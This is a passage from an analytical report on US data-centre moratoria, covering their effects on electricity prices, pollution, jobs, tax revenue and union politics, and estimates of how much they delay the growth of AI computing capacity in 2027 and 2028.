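Texas may see a similar rise. Zhou, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Data-center growth impacts household electricity costs more through wholesale prices*, modelled the state's grid in 2030 with 371 announced data centres drawing up to 38.9 GW. In the model, household electricity costs rose by 1.64 cents per kilowatt-hour in the summer half of the year, or about $16 a month for a home that uses 1,000 kilowatt-hours a month. Higher wholesale prices caused 68% of the increase, and new transmission caused the rest. The increase was smaller, at 0.92 cents per kilowatt-hour,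 when the model allowed developers to build gas plants beside the data centres.

The PJM and Texas findings are compatible with lower bills before 2024. Watten and colleagues warn that supply limits could reverse their result, and this seems to have happened in PJM.

### Turbines and noise

Gas plants beside data centres may be cheaper for households across Texas, but they expose people living nearby to exhaust fumes. xAI's site in Memphis is the best-known case. AI Now says the company ran 35 gas turbines there without pollution controls or adequate permits. Turner Lee and West report that residents already faced a disproportionately high risk of cancer, and that the NAACP, a civil rights organisation, sued the company.

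Cooling fans, generators and construction also make noise. Chronic noise can disturb sleep and raise the risk of heart disease, though how much a resident hears depends on distance and design. According to the University of Colorado Boulder, the Environmental Protection Agency said in June 2026 that it would not set national standards for data centres, so states and towns will have to set most of the limits.

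### Which complaints need a halt

A moratorium stops new data centres from adding to demand, but it does not reduce the water and power that existing ones use or the noise they make. The table compares a moratorium with narrower rules.

| Complaint | What a halt would do | What a narrower rule could do |
|---|---|---|
| Too little water on hot days | Prevent new demand while it lasts | Require dry cooling or recycled wastewater, and limit peak-day use |
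| Unknown water use | Nothing directly | Require monthly and peak-day figures for every site |
| High capacity prices | Lower them, if it covers the whole grid region | Make data centres buy their capacity separately |
| Cost of new power lines | Avoid lines that nobody has started | Charge the data centre through its tariff |
| Fumes and noise | Prevent new sources | Require pollution controls, distance from homes and noise limits |

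Concerns about water rarely require a halt to data-centre construction. A town with no spare supply can insist on dry cooling, which removes almost all on-site water use. The extra electricity this needs is a real drawback, so Han and colleagues want water and power utilities to plan together. A site might then cool with water on some afternoons to reduce demand on the grid, and use more electricity during a drought to save water.

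The case for a halt is stronger on capacity prices. According to Utility Dive, data centres accounted for $6.5 billion of the costs in an earlier PJM auction, including $6.2 billion for sites that did not yet exist. PJM buys capacity years ahead to meet forecast demand, so households pay for data centres before they open. A halt across the region would remove many of those sites from the forecast, but a single town's moratorium would barely change it.

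Even a regional halt would take time to lower bills, because the latest auction set prices up to May 2029 and most of the savings would come after that. The market monitor prefers to take data centres out of the general auction and make them buy capacity in a separate auction. That would protect households without stopping construction, provided the new power stations get built.

In Texas, a partial halt might achieve most of what a complete one could. In Zhou and colleagues' model, the wholesale part of the increase was 1.12 cents per kilowatt-hour if every announced project was built, 0.76 cents if three-quarters were, and 0.67 cents if only a quarter were. Cancelling the first quarter of the projects would therefore save households four times as much as cancelling the next half.

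## Jobs, tax revenue and the division among unions

Data centres create many well-paid construction jobs but employ few people once they open. Nurses, teachers and flight attendants worry more about what AI will do to their own jobs. These differing concerns have split the American labour movement. The main building unions campaign against moratoria, while the country's largest nurses' union has endorsed a national moratorium.

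### Many builders, few operators

The most thorough official study is *Data Centers in Virginia* (2024), by JLARC, the Virginia legislature's audit commission. Industry representatives told the commission that a typical 250,000-square-foot building takes 12 to 18 months to construct, with about 1,500 workers on site at peak. About 50 people then work there full time, roughly half of them contractors. That is one worker per 5,000 square feet, compared with one per 650 in some distribution warehouses. The permanent jobs pay about $100,000 a year on average, and a fully trained electrician on a construction site can earn more.

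JLARC credits the industry with 74,000 jobs in Virginia, 59,000 of them from construction. Nearly half of the total are at suppliers, or at the shops and restaurants where workers spend their wages. The total comes from an input-output model, which uses fixed ratios to turn one industry's spending into jobs elsewhere. Hicks objects in *Data Centers and Local Job Creation* that such models count every opening as a new job for the region. An electrician who takes a data-centre job may have left another local employer, so 74,000 is probably too high.

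Bahar and Wright (2026), in *Data Centers and Local Labor Markets*, used data on about 770 American sites to compare host counties with weighted mixes of other counties that had followed a similar path beforehand. Private employment rose by 4–5% after a data centre arrived, and employment in the information sector by 22%. In a summary for Brookings, they conclude that data centres create fewer local jobs than the industry's advocates claim. The information jobs came mostly with hyperscale sites. Colocation centres, which rent space to many customers, brought construction and a modest number of operating jobs.

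Even so, a 4–5% rise is large. In a county with 50,000 private-sector jobs, it would add 2,000 to 2,500, far more than one building employs. Suppliers and later data centres could account for some of these jobs, but developers may also choose counties that were about to grow anyway. *Data Centers and Local Economies in the Age of AI* (Alvarez, Argente and colleagues, 2026) reduces this problem by predicting data-centre locations from features counties already had, such as nearby long-distance fibre-optic cables. It too finds lasting gains in employment, along with higher house prices and, later, higher electricity prices.

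The benefit is therefore probably real on average, but remote places may gain less. *Data Center Agglomeration and Power Infrastructure Capacity in the United States* (2026) reviews the research and concludes that local prosperity depends heavily on having a dense existing economy and several data centres. Many of the new AI campuses are planned for thinly populated counties that have neither.

### What one building costs the public

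Most states exempt data-centre equipment from sales tax. A building of the size JLARC describes as typical, with 50 employees and $1 billion of equipment, would have $20 million of equipment per job. That is roughly the ratio of exempt equipment to new jobs that operators in Virginia reported for 2025. At a sales tax of 6%, the exemption would be worth $60 million, or $1.2 million per permanent job.

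If the site employs half its peak workforce on average during 15 months of construction, it provides about 940 years of work. The permanent staff add 250 over five years, after which operators typically replace the computers. With both included, the exemption costs about $50,000 per year of work, compared with $240,000 for the permanent staff alone.

Property tax matters even more. JLARC calculated that $150 million of computer equipment would bring a Virginia locality from $0.4 million to $10.8 million in property tax over five years, depending on its tax rate and how quickly it writes down the equipment's value. The table scales those figures up to $1 billion of equipment.

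| | County that taxes equipment heavily | County that barely taxes it |
|---|---|---|
| Sales tax waived | $60 million | $60 million |
| Cost per permanent job | $1.2 million | $1.2 million |
| Cost per year of work, including construction | $50,000 | $50,000 |
| Property tax on equipment over five years | $72 million | $2.7 million |
| Result for state and county together | Gain of $12 million | Loss of $57 million |
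| Net cost per permanent job | None | $1.1 million |

The county collects the property tax while the state gives up most of the sales tax, so the state can lose money on a project that raises revenue for the county. The example leaves out income taxes and the tax on the building. It also assumes the developer would have built there without the exemption. If the exemption attracted the project, the state gave up no revenue it would otherwise have collected, and even the low-tax county has a small net gain.

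Virginia's actual results depend on the same assumption. According to the Virginia Department of Taxation's *Biennial Data Center Retail Sales and Use Tax Exemption Report* (2026), operators saved $3.2 billion in tax in fiscal years 2024 and 2025 and added 2,807 jobs, or about $1.15 million per new job. The department expects the same investment to produce $1.7 billion in state taxes and $3.6 billion in local taxes over five years. The operators supplied the job and investment figures, and nobody checked them independently.

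The department assumes that 90% of the investment would have gone elsewhere without the exemption. By its revenue estimates, state and local governments together gain if that share is above about 38%, but for the state's own budget the threshold is just under two-thirds. Northern Virginia's cables, customers and experienced workforce would attract some developers even without the exemption, so the state's gain is much less certain than the localities'.

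Other states' exemptions also affect the answer. At least 38 states offer some kind of incentive (Leddy 2026, *States diverge on data center tax incentives*), so a developer can easily avoid Virginia's sales tax by building elsewhere. If the states all dropped their exemptions together, most developers would have to pay the tax somewhere, and many would probably still choose Virginia.

### Loudoun County and New Carlisle

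Loudoun County received 31% of its local tax revenue from data centres in the 2023 fiscal year, according to JLARC, and has used the money to lower its real estate tax rate. Data centres suit a county budget because they employ few people. A site with fifty workers adds little traffic to the roads and few children to the schools. But computers lose their taxable value quickly, so this revenue depends on operators continuing to buy new ones.

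At the other extreme, Good Jobs First, a group that tracks corporate subsidies, estimates that tax breaks for Amazon's campus in New Carlisle, Indiana, total $8.2 billion over periods of up to 50 years (Fortune, 2026). Amazon promised at least 1,000 jobs when it announced the campus in 2024, so the public cost could exceed $8 million per job. Estimates like this are rough, because only 11 states disclose which companies receive the breaks.

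A county can give up the tax on a data centre's equipment and still collect tax on its electricity. Most Kentucky counties levy a 3% tax on energy sales to pay for schools. Mark Sommer, a Kentucky tax lawyer, told Leddy that a 650 MW data centre could more than double funding per pupil in one of the state's smallest school districts. Officials in Louisville and Lexington, where the school districts do not levy the tax, have called for a pause on data centres.

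### States that have suspended their tax breaks

Ohio expected its data-centre tax exemption to cost $136 million in the 2025 fiscal year, but it cost nearly $1.6 billion, Fortune (2026) reported. Georgia raised its estimate for 2026 by 664%, to $2.5 billion, according to AutoInformed. The cost of an uncapped exemption grows with the industry's spending, and AI chips are much more expensive than the servers that legislators had in mind. Fourteen states do not disclose how much revenue they lose, according to Good Jobs First's figures in News From The States.

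Several states reacted in 2026. Most of the entries below come from Leddy, but the Arizona freeze comes from Priest's *Data centers dominated 2026 session* (2026) and the Washington governor's plan comes from Robinson's *Data Centers To Lose Out on Tax Breaks*.

| State | Change in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Ohio | The governor paused the exemption for new projects while a committee studies their effects |
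| Illinois | The governor paused new incentive agreements from 1 July |
| Arizona | The state budget froze the sales-tax exemption through 2029 |
| Nebraska | The governor ended access to one incentive programme in July |
| Massachusetts | The state held off accepting applications for its exemption |
| Maine | A new law excludes data centres that open from August from certain incentives |
| Washington | The state ended an exemption for refurbished urban sites, and the governor wants to abolish the last one for new data centres |

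Illinois governor JB Pritzker asked lawmakers to raise data centres' electricity rates and pause their tax incentives for two years, but the legislature did not act. On 5 June he ordered a pause in the incentives himself (Roy, 2026, *Illinois joins Ohio in ordering pause on data center tax credits*). The order does not affect earlier agreements, and companies can still seek local tax relief. Climate Jobs Illinois, which represents 15 unions, said the order would send thousands of union jobs to Indiana, Kentucky and Ohio. Ohio was a poor example, since its governor had paused that state's tax break days earlier.

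Pritzker tied the pause to talks on a wider law covering energy, water and household bills. Those talks broke down in the legislature's autumn session (Doughterty, 2026, *Data center inaction*). Gopal (2026) reported on 4 December, in *Negotiations Over Illinois Data Center Regulations Stall*, that January is the last chance to pass the bill. The pause on incentives is therefore probably still in force.

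Virginia kept its sales-tax exemption and added a tax on data centres' electricity. GMU CARE's *Data Centers in Virginia* (2026) gives the rate as 1.1 cents per kilowatt-hour from July 2026 to June 2028, with refunds if the tax raises more than $600 million in a year. A site drawing a constant 100 MW would owe about $9.6 million a year before any refund. Unlike the loss of a sales-tax exemption, this tax also applies to data centres that already have their equipment.

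The National Taxpayers Union defends the exemptions as sound tax policy rather than subsidies. Many economists think sales tax should fall on what consumers buy and not on the equipment that businesses use to produce it, and states often exempt factory machinery for this reason. This reasoning supports exempting all business equipment, but it is a weak defence of a special rule for one industry.

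### What AI has done to employment so far

The evidence that AI is already destroying jobs is mixed, and the best-known studies cover only the years up to 2025. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), by Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen of Stanford University, used American payroll records to examine employment in the occupations most exposed to AI, such as software development and customer service. It found that employment among people aged 22 to 25 in these occupations had fallen by 13% since late 2022, relative to less exposed work, with no similar decline among older workers.

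Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard linked surveys of about 25,000 workers in exposed occupations in Denmark to official records of pay and hours. *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025) rules out all but very small average effects from chatbots. In October 2025, the Budget Lab at Yale found no clear disruption across the American labour market since the release of ChatGPT. The mix of occupations was changing slightly faster than in earlier periods, but the faster change had begun before ChatGPT.

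These results can all be right. Young people in exposed occupations are a small share of the workforce, so employers could hire fewer of them without much effect on total employment. Higher interest rates and earlier over-hiring by technology companies may also explain part of the Stanford result, although the researchers tried to allow for shocks to individual firms. The studies provide little evidence about the AI agents that employers can now buy. Mass displacement is therefore a reasonable fear about the next few years, but it had not shown up in employment totals by 2025.

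Some workers hope that a halt to data centres would slow automation. A national halt would make computing scarcer and more expensive, so employers would have less reason to automate low-paid work. It would protect highly paid workers less, because an employer who expects to save $150,000 a year by replacing someone can pay much more for computing.

### The nurses' case for a halt

National Nurses United makes the clearest union case for a moratorium in *Artificial Intelligence (A.I.) Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), a fact sheet supporting the bill from Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez. The union wants a moratorium on building data centres to bring about "a pause on A.I. development", during which protections for workers and patients could be put into law. It also wants people to decide "how and if" AI affects their lives.

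The union's main complaint is about hospitals, where managers use AI for staffing, charting, remote monitoring and predictions about patients. The union says they are introducing untested tools to replace nurses or reduce the skill in their work. Its argument doesn't depend on the employment figures, because a system that wrongly rates a patient as stable can cause harm even if no nurse loses a job. The union also raises the familiar objections about water, pollution and energy costs.

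Hospitals already have many of these tools, and stopping new data centres would not remove them. Some nurses' contracts address the problem more directly by forbidding managers to introduce technology that replaces or weakens nurses' judgement. A contract covers only the hospitals that sign it, which is a good reason to want a law, but Congress could pass that law without stopping data-centre construction.

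The union's fact sheet says that, according to hospital executives, the software company Palantir manages 21% of American hospital beds. But the footnote cites a post by Palantir's chief technology officer, who had an interest in making the company's reach look large.

Few other unions have gone as far. The AAUP, which represents university professors and is an affiliate of the American Federation of Teachers, endorsed the bill and complained that administrators sign expensive AI contracts without a defined educational use. Sara Nelson, president of the Association of Flight Attendants, supports a slowdown, but her union had not formally endorsed the bill by June, according to Bloomberg Law's *Labor Unions Divided Over Data Center Construction, AI Use* (2026). Randi Weingarten of the American Federation of Teachers stood beside Sanders when he called for the moratorium, then told reporters,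 "We did not call for the moratorium."

The nurses have continued to campaign. They were partners in the October walkout, and in July they joined professors and a public-service union at an event in Raleigh, where National Nurses United (2026) urged North Carolina's state and local officials to adopt a moratorium as well.

### The building trades' case for construction

In May 2026 the International Brotherhood of Electrical Workers (IBEW) asked all of its roughly 900,000 members to lobby Congress against bans on data-centre construction and for strong labour standards on the projects. The Cleveland Building and Construction Trades Council's *Statement of Principles on Data Centers* (2026) takes the same position in Ohio, where campaigners were collecting signatures for a statewide ban. The council wants "sensible regulations" and accuses special-interest groups of spreading misinformation.

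Data centres matter far more to some union branches than to construction as a whole. They account for 2.3% of American construction spending, according to Census Bureau figures cited in Bloomberg Law. *Unions flex muscle as states weigh data center rules* (Plautz, 2026) gives a share of nearly 30%, which cannot be right for all construction if spending on data centres is about $50 billion a year. *Unionized workers form alliance with rich tech giants on AI data centers* (Levy, 2026) reports union officials' estimates that data centres provide at least 40% of work hours for the building trades around Columbus, Ohio, and at least half for the IBEW's branch in metropolitan Washington. A boilermakers' branch in Pennsylvania had no new apprentices for four years, then a class of more than 200.

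The unions also reject the complaint that these jobs are temporary. Jason Shedlock, who leads Maine's building trades, told Plautz, "The construction industry is about a string of temporary jobs." JLARC found that many workers in Virginia do go straight from one data centre to the next. They can do this only while developers keep starting new projects, so a moratorium would hurt construction workers first, while technicians in finished data centres would keep their jobs.

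Maine's unions at first supported a bill to study restrictions on data centres, but withdrew their support when legislators added a moratorium. Union opposition also helped to defeat weaker measures. In Colorado, Senator Cathy Kipp tried to win over labour by adding tax incentives to a bill on clean energy and other standards, but still had to withdraw the bill.

### What project labour agreements change

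A project labour agreement is a contract that a developer or its main contractor signs with the building unions before work starts. It normally sets wages, working conditions and hiring procedures for everyone on the site, and rules out strikes. National unions have negotiated labour agreements for the Stargate campus that Oracle and OpenAI are building in Michigan and for Project Blue in Arizona, and Levy reports that more are on the way.

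Such an agreement gives union members a direct interest in the outcome of a planning vote, and gives the developer local supporters whom residents may trust more than its executives. In Joliet, Illinois, union members sat in the front row of a council meeting and used signs to ask for a vote for union jobs. One resident complained that they had bullied people on the way in.

Politicians can win union support for other data-centre rules by including labour standards. In Pennsylvania, union leaders helped write Governor Josh Shapiro's proposed standards, which require training plans, prevailing wages and at least 200 construction jobs. The Laborers' International Union praised his approach as a national model (LIUNA, 2026). North America's Building Trades Unions backed a federal bill from Senator Chris Van Hollen that combines labour standards with incentives for data centres to supply their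 own power (NABTU, 2026).

Project labour agreements don't help nurses, because they cover the workers who build a data centre and not how its computers are used. They probably widen the split among unions, since the building trades get what they want while the nurses still get nothing. The moratorium bill also calls for union jobs at data centres, but only after the halt ends, which does little for electricians who need work now.

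The AFL-CIO, the federation most of these unions belong to, tried to satisfy both sides at its June convention. It called for union labour on data centres, for technology companies to pay their share of energy and water costs, and for safeguards on AI at work, but not for a moratorium. Nelson said this fell short.

The building trades could use their bargaining power to demand protections for other workers too. Mark McManus, president of the plumbers' and pipefitters' union, thinks a refusal to build would achieve nothing because "the data centers would still be getting built." Non-union firms could take some of the work, since unions may have only about a third of it. But according to his own union's survey, its members work on more than 90% of American data-centre projects. Skilled workers are so scarce that a developer in a hurry would find those members hard to replace.

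## Do moratoria slow the building of AI?

McManus is mostly right about the data centres due to open in 2027. Local moratoria have delayed only a few of them, and builders have already started work on most of the capacity planned for that year. Statewide freezes are a bigger threat to those due in 2028, especially in Texas. A long Texas freeze could delay the growth of American data-centre capacity by a few months, though the leading AI laboratories would probably lose less time.

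### How SemiAnalysis checks each project

SemiAnalysis has made the most detailed estimates of how much capacity moratoria delay. Its staff read local permit filings, study satellite images and review every site in their database dozens of times a year, according to Knuhtsen, Barkin and Eliahou Ontiveros (2026), in *Stop Saying Half of 2026 US Datacenter Capacity Is Canceled*. They look closely at cooling equipment because a building can't run chips it can't cool. In September 2025 a developer in New Jersey said its first 50 MW building was almost ready. Satellite images showed chillers for only half of it, and SemiAnalysis estimates the developer finished the rest in January or February.

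The firm audited the moratoria by judging which projects inside restricted areas would open late because of them. In September 2026 it concluded that 1.5 GW out of roughly 20 GW faced a delay. In October it put the delayed capacity, all of it in three projects, at 2.3 GW out of 21 GW, according to Tom's Hardware's *300-plus local data center bans have only delayed just three US projects*. The share rose from about 7.5% to 11% in a month, although one large campus could explain the change. The October figure excludes the Texas freeze on environmental permits, which was then in force.

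Most projects escape because the moratorium doesn't cover their location, permits or timing. Many places that pause construction have few projects to stop. Knuhtsen and colleagues found no data centres in four Indiana counties with moratoria, only early-stage proposals. They counted less than 5 MW of planned capacity in Maine, where the legislature had passed a bill for a statewide halt. That count must have left out the project at Jay, which was large enough for the bill to cover. SemiAnalysis excludes projects that it thinks are unlikely to go ahead, so its results depend on those judgements being right.

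A developer that already holds its permits can usually keep building during a moratorium. Bommarito found that most moratorium texts contain no exemptions, but state law often protects a developer that has a valid permit and has spent money on the site. Many other developers avoid delay because a data centre can take more than four years from land purchase to opening, while the typical moratorium lasts one year. A one-year pause does not delay a developer that won't need the suspended permit for another 18 months.

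Outsiders cannot easily check SemiAnalysis's assessment of each site because the company sells its project data. The audits also miss any project that a developer never proposes because of a moratorium, and such losses would mostly show up in 2029 or later.

### Why other counts are higher

Data Center Watch's *Q1 2026* reports a much larger effect from local opposition, which it says blocked or delayed at least 75 projects worth about $130 billion in the first three months of the year, roughly as much as in all of 2025. TechSpot's *AI data center boom hits growing resistance* (2026) puts the second-quarter total at 45 projects worth $68 billion.

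McLaren (2026), in *Data center cancellations double*, reports figures from another tracker, Relae, that cover only cancellations. Community opposition ended 16 projects in the third quarter, up from seven a year earlier. Local governments formally rejected seven of the 16, more than the four that zoning bans stopped, and developers withdrew the other five.

Dollar totals are hard to compare with SemiAnalysis's figures in gigawatts. An AI data centre costs very roughly $12 billion per gigawatt without its computers and $50 billion with them, and developers do not always say whether their figures include the computers. The $130 billion could therefore represent 11 GW or less than 3 GW. Many of the projects were also at an early stage and might have failed even without opposition.

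Latitude Media (2026) reports that Sightline Climate, a data firm, estimated that 30–50% of the large data centres due to open in 2026 would be late. Its list covered 140 projects worldwide with at least 16 GW of capacity, of which only 5 GW was under construction. The firm blamed shortages of power and equipment as well as local opposition, so its estimate doesn't measure the effect of moratoria. The firm had recorded only nine cancellations, according to Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (2026).

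| Source of the estimate | What it counts | Result |
|---|---|---|
| SemiAnalysis, September and October 2026 | Capacity inside local restrictions that will probably open late | 1.5 of about 20 GW, then 2.3 of 21 GW |
| Data Center Watch, first and second quarters of 2026 | American projects blocked or delayed by any local opposition | 75 projects ($130 billion), then 45 ($68 billion) |
| Relae, third quarter of 2026 | American projects cancelled after community opposition | 16 projects ($64 billion) |
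| Sightline Climate, for 2026 | Large projects worldwide that will open late for any reason | 30–50% of 140 projects |

Knuhtsen and colleagues object that Sightline's list is far too short. By their count, the two largest hyperscale companies alone have more than 5 GW under construction for their own use in the United States. SemiAnalysis expects the country to add 21 GW in 2026, which is more than Sightline lists for the whole world. Sightline probably tracks large public announcements, which include many speculative projects by inexperienced developers. SemiAnalysis also points out that its forecasts for the end of 2026 changed by less than 5% in six months. Stable forecasts can still be wrong, but the year-end totals will soon test both firms' figures.

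All these organisations have commercial reasons to collect the data. SemiAnalysis sells to large technology companies, energy and industrial firms, and investors. These customers may like to hear that the boom will continue, but they would lose a lot of money if they relied on a forecast that was much too high. Data Center Watch is a project of 10a Labs, an AI security company, and sells detailed reports on political risk to developers, who have less reason to buy them if the risk is small.

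### What builders will finish in 2027

SemiAnalysis's best-known forecast, that the industry will add more than 50 GW in 2027, is for the whole world, though people sometimes quote it as an American figure. Tom's Hardware gives 38 GW for the United States, and Barkin and colleagues expect 33.8 GW in the 20 leading states. Builders have started about three-quarters of that capacity, or some 25 GW.

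The global forecast is about equal to all the capacity the world had built by the end of 2024. Brad Gerstner, an investor, thinks only about 25 GW will open. Eliahou Ontiveros, Knuhtsen and Patel (2026) reply in *Datacenters 2027* that 40 campuses in an advanced stage of construction will alone supply more than 24 GW. Most of these campuses are more than half finished, with cooling and electrical equipment already installed outside. Gerstner could be right only if many of them were late or almost nothing else opened.

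Local moratoria rarely stop work that has already begun on a data centre, though the federal bill from Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez would.

### The sums for 2028

Barkin and colleagues expect the United States to add 62.2 GW of data-centre capacity in 2028, and builders had not started most of it by November 2026. They looked closely at 13 states that account for 43.5 GW of the total. 金融界's *SemiAnalysis深度：11月选举如何影响算力增量？* (2026), a Chinese summary of their work, reports that builders had yet to break ground on about 93% of the capacity in those states and that Texas alone accounts for 18 GW.

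Before the election, states where a candidate for governor wanted a pause accounted for about 30 GW of the capacity SemiAnalysis expects the country to add in 2028. If the less restrictive candidate had won every race, the exposed capacity would have been 5.7 GW, mainly in Ohio and Oregon, where both candidates supported a pause. Hinojosa's victory in Texas adds 18 GW to that minimum, bringing it to almost 24 GW. In Georgia, Keisha Lance Bottoms also won after calling for a pause on all new construction, so the exposed capacity is probably nearer 30 GW. The range from 24 to 30 GW is 38% to 49% of the expected national total.

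Larger figures appeared after the election. Thomas (2026), in *Newly Elected Governors Could Pause 41% of America’s Planned Data Centers*, counts 158.6 GW of planned capacity in nine states whose governor or governor-elect has promised or imposed a pause. Wilden (2026), in *Data center slowdown would raise risks for utility investments*, reports the analytics firm Orennia's estimate of 191 GW. These totals include projects planned for any year, and developers will never build many of them. In April 2026, large customers in Texas were requesting more than 410 GW of grid connections, nearly five times the record demand on the state's grid. SemiAnalysis classed 311 GW of data-centre demand there as phantom.

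How much of the exposed capacity is delayed depends on which permits each project still needs and how long the state withholds them. Texas resumed environmental permitting in mid-November, after less than eight weeks, whereas Barkin and colleagues had feared a freeze of eight months to a year. Developers can now apply until at least January, when Hinojosa takes office.

Her promised moratorium would last until the legislature acts, and the regular session runs from 12 January to 31 May 2027. She wants the new laws to require union labour and forbid NDAs (Bickerton, 2026, *Texas hits brakes on data centers — and Elon Musk’s plans*). Republicans still control the state Senate by 19 seats to 12, so she will need a deal with them. Rules passed in the spring might not take effect until late summer.

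This rough estimate of the possible effect on the national total assumes that the 18 GW in Texas would have opened evenly over 2028, at 1.5 GW a month, and that every project would be delayed by the full length of the freeze. Without a freeze, the whole country would have added about 5.2 GW a month. The last column divides the missing capacity by that rate to give the loss in months of national additions.

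| Texas in 2027 | Capacity that slips from 2028 into 2029 | Share of American additions in 2028 | Setback to the national total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No new freeze on permits | Little or none | Near zero | Negligible |
| Freeze from mid-January to the end of May | About 7 GW | 11% | 1.3 months |
| Freeze from mid-January to late summer | About 11 GW | 18% | 2.2 months |
| Every Texas project slips by a year | 18 GW | 29% | 3.5 months |

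The last row is a pessimistic but possible case. The halt on new grid connections began in August 2026 and would last about a year if Hinojosa kept it until late summer 2027. If every exposed project in all the states that might pause construction were delayed by a year, the national setback would be nearly six months.

The actual effect would probably be smaller. EconoTimes' *Nomura Sees Greater Permitting Risk for Data Center Projects Planned for 2028* (2026) reports that Hinojosa would exempt projects under construction. That gives developers a reason to start building before she takes office. A freeze may also delay only part of a campus. At two Texas sites, Vantage Frontier and Goodnight, builders have kept working while they wait for permits for the main power supply, and they plan to start the first computers on temporary power. Some projects will also slip from 2027 into 2028 and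 make up part of the loss.

A short freeze can cause a much longer delay if it makes a developer give up its place in the queue for equipment. Large electrical transformers take about 128 weeks to arrive, and one big maker of gas turbines has sold all its output up to 2030.

### Where blocked projects go

A developer can often build somewhere else. AI Now complains that companies request power from several utilities for one project, and this practice also explains why a single refusal sets them back so little. Knuhtsen and colleagues found that most of the proposals communities have defeated had no equipment on order and no agreement to connect to the grid. Moving is much harder for a developer that has already spent two years on permits and engineering.

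A dispute over a data centre in one town can make the surrounding area harder to build in, because neighbouring towns sometimes respond by restricting construction. Superior, Wisconsin, adopted a one-year moratorium after Google proposed a $2 billion data centre across the state line in Hermantown, Minnesota, according to Data Center Watch. Harpersville, Alabama, paused construction because developers had approached the towns around it.

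Developers blocked by a moratorium could build on remote land instead. The American Public Power Association reports that developers are planning very large sites in Utah, New Mexico and West Virginia, where land is plentiful, but have started active work on only a small fraction of them. If Texas stopped building, other states would have to add about 40% more capacity in 2028 than SemiAnalysis now expects to make up the difference. They could not do that at short notice, so a statewide freeze in Texas would reduce the total for a while even if developers eventually moved all their projects elsewhere.

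Moving projects abroad quickly would be harder still. According to SemiAnalysis's figures, countries other than the United States will add only about 12 GW in 2027. To take on 18 GW from Texas as well, they would have to build two and a half times as much. Some of them also face their own constraints. *Data center energy constraints and moratoriums are mounting* (Korolov, 2026) describes moratoria around the world and power shortages that delay even more projects. If an American halt lasted five or ten years, though, other countries would have time to build the power stations and campuses.

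### From late buildings to late models

Companies train frontier models at a small number of very large sites. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues name three that companies have used to train recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6: a campus in Abilene, Texas, Amazon's in Indiana and one that Microsoft uses in Georgia. They expect 40 campuses to open in 2027, with an average capacity of about 600 MW. Several hundred towns could adopt moratoria without affecting any of these campuses.

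For the same reason, a delay at one important site can matter a great deal to a single company. Oracle told investors that a campus in southern New Mexico, part of its Stargate programme with OpenAI, would be ready for customers in the first half of 2027. SemiAnalysis now expects it to be ready in 2029, a delay that did not involve a moratorium.

The developer first ran into trouble over two gas power plants it planned for the site. It wanted to keep each plant's nitrogen oxide emissions just below 250 tons a year, the level that triggers a stricter review. State regulators calculated that the plants could emit up to 521 and 388 tons. After about 7,155 public comments, the regulators ordered a hearing and postponed their decision. In April 2026, Oracle switched to fuel cells, which pollute much less but still need gas from a new pipeline. The state had already refused to let the pipeline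 cross state land, and in May federal regulators opened a full review of the route.

Opponents slowed each of these steps without stopping the project. The case suggests that they have more power over the largest campuses through air permits and pipelines than through zoning. SemiAnalysis expects on-site generation to supply well over half of new American data centres from 2028, so more developers will need air permits. That need also explains why Texas's short freeze on environmental permits worried the firm more than hundreds of local moratoria did.

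A shortage of capacity would reduce some uses of AI more than others. A laboratory with too few chips can raise prices, limit free use or postpone minor products before it gives up its next big training run. It can also outbid smaller companies for space. Universities and start-ups would probably run short first, which is awkward for campaigners who want to restrain the largest companies.

Laboratories would still lose some of the computing power they need for thousands of research experiments, and some of the income from running models that helps pay for training. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues expect the extra capacity in 2027 to make AI cheaper and smarter and to speed up progress. If they are right, less capacity should slow progress. A two-month delay in construction would probably delay models by less than two months, because laboratories would prioritise training, and better algorithms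 would make up some of the difference.

Even this assumes that the industry is short of buildings. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues think that memory and processor chips could become the main constraint in 2027 or 2028. If chip factories can fill only 50 GW of data centres in a year when builders finish 60 GW, a moratorium that removed 10 GW would not reduce the amount of AI computing. Losing the same 10 GW would matter a great deal if companies had more chips than their data centres could hold.

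Moratoria and the conditions that follow them also raise costs. 金融界's summary puts the annual rent for AI computing space at $12–13 million per megawatt and estimates that each month of delay costs the owner of a 200 MW data centre about $70–83 million. The owner would so be better off paying $100 million for grid upgrades and community benefits than waiting two months for a permit. That payment would add 1% to the cost of a building and computers worth about $10 billion, too little to change how much AI a rich company builds.

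### Signs of a real slowdown

Construction starts are a much better measure of how moratoria affect AI than the number of moratoria, which is a poor one, because developers have committed money by the time they start building. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues found in October 2026 that American hyperscale companies were starting more construction than ever. If starts fell for several quarters in states with freezes and did not rise elsewhere, that would be good evidence that the freezes were reducing total construction as well as moving it.

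Developers are already proposing less new capacity. The consultancy Wood Mackenzie found that they added more than 60 GW of plans in the third quarter of 2025 but only 36 GW in the first quarter of 2026. Solar Builder's *U.S. data center development slows in Q1* reports that established companies were turning to projects they already had as regulation became more difficult. The drop could be an early sign of a slowdown after 2028, but it came before most of the moratoria, and 36 GW a quarter is still more than twice the rate at which SemiAnalysis expects the country to build in 2028. Developers may simply have had more plans than they could use.

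Prices would help to identify the cause of any slowdown. If data-centre rents rose sharply while finished chips sat in warehouses, the bottleneck would be buildings or power, and moratoria could be partly responsible. If finished buildings stood empty for lack of chips, moratoria could not be responsible.

The most direct evidence would come from the laboratories. If a company postponed a large training run because a state had withheld a permit for the data centre it needed, and it could not find the capacity elsewhere, that single case would show that a moratorium can delay a frontier model. Evidence that moratoria were slowing AI as a whole would require several leading laboratories to fall behind their own plans for the same reason, while rivals with unrestricted sites stayed on schedule.

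## What the campaigns have won and lost since 2025

Since 2025 the data-centre campaign has won nearly every local vote that reached a ballot, and voters in Texas and Georgia have elected governors who promised a pause. The largest technology companies have made promises about electricity and secrecy. The campaign to pause AI has not won any laws, though one of three frontier AI proposals now in Congress would let the government limit how fast models become more capable. Electricity prices, planning disputes, AI incidents and elections explain most of these changes better than street protests do.

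### Local votes

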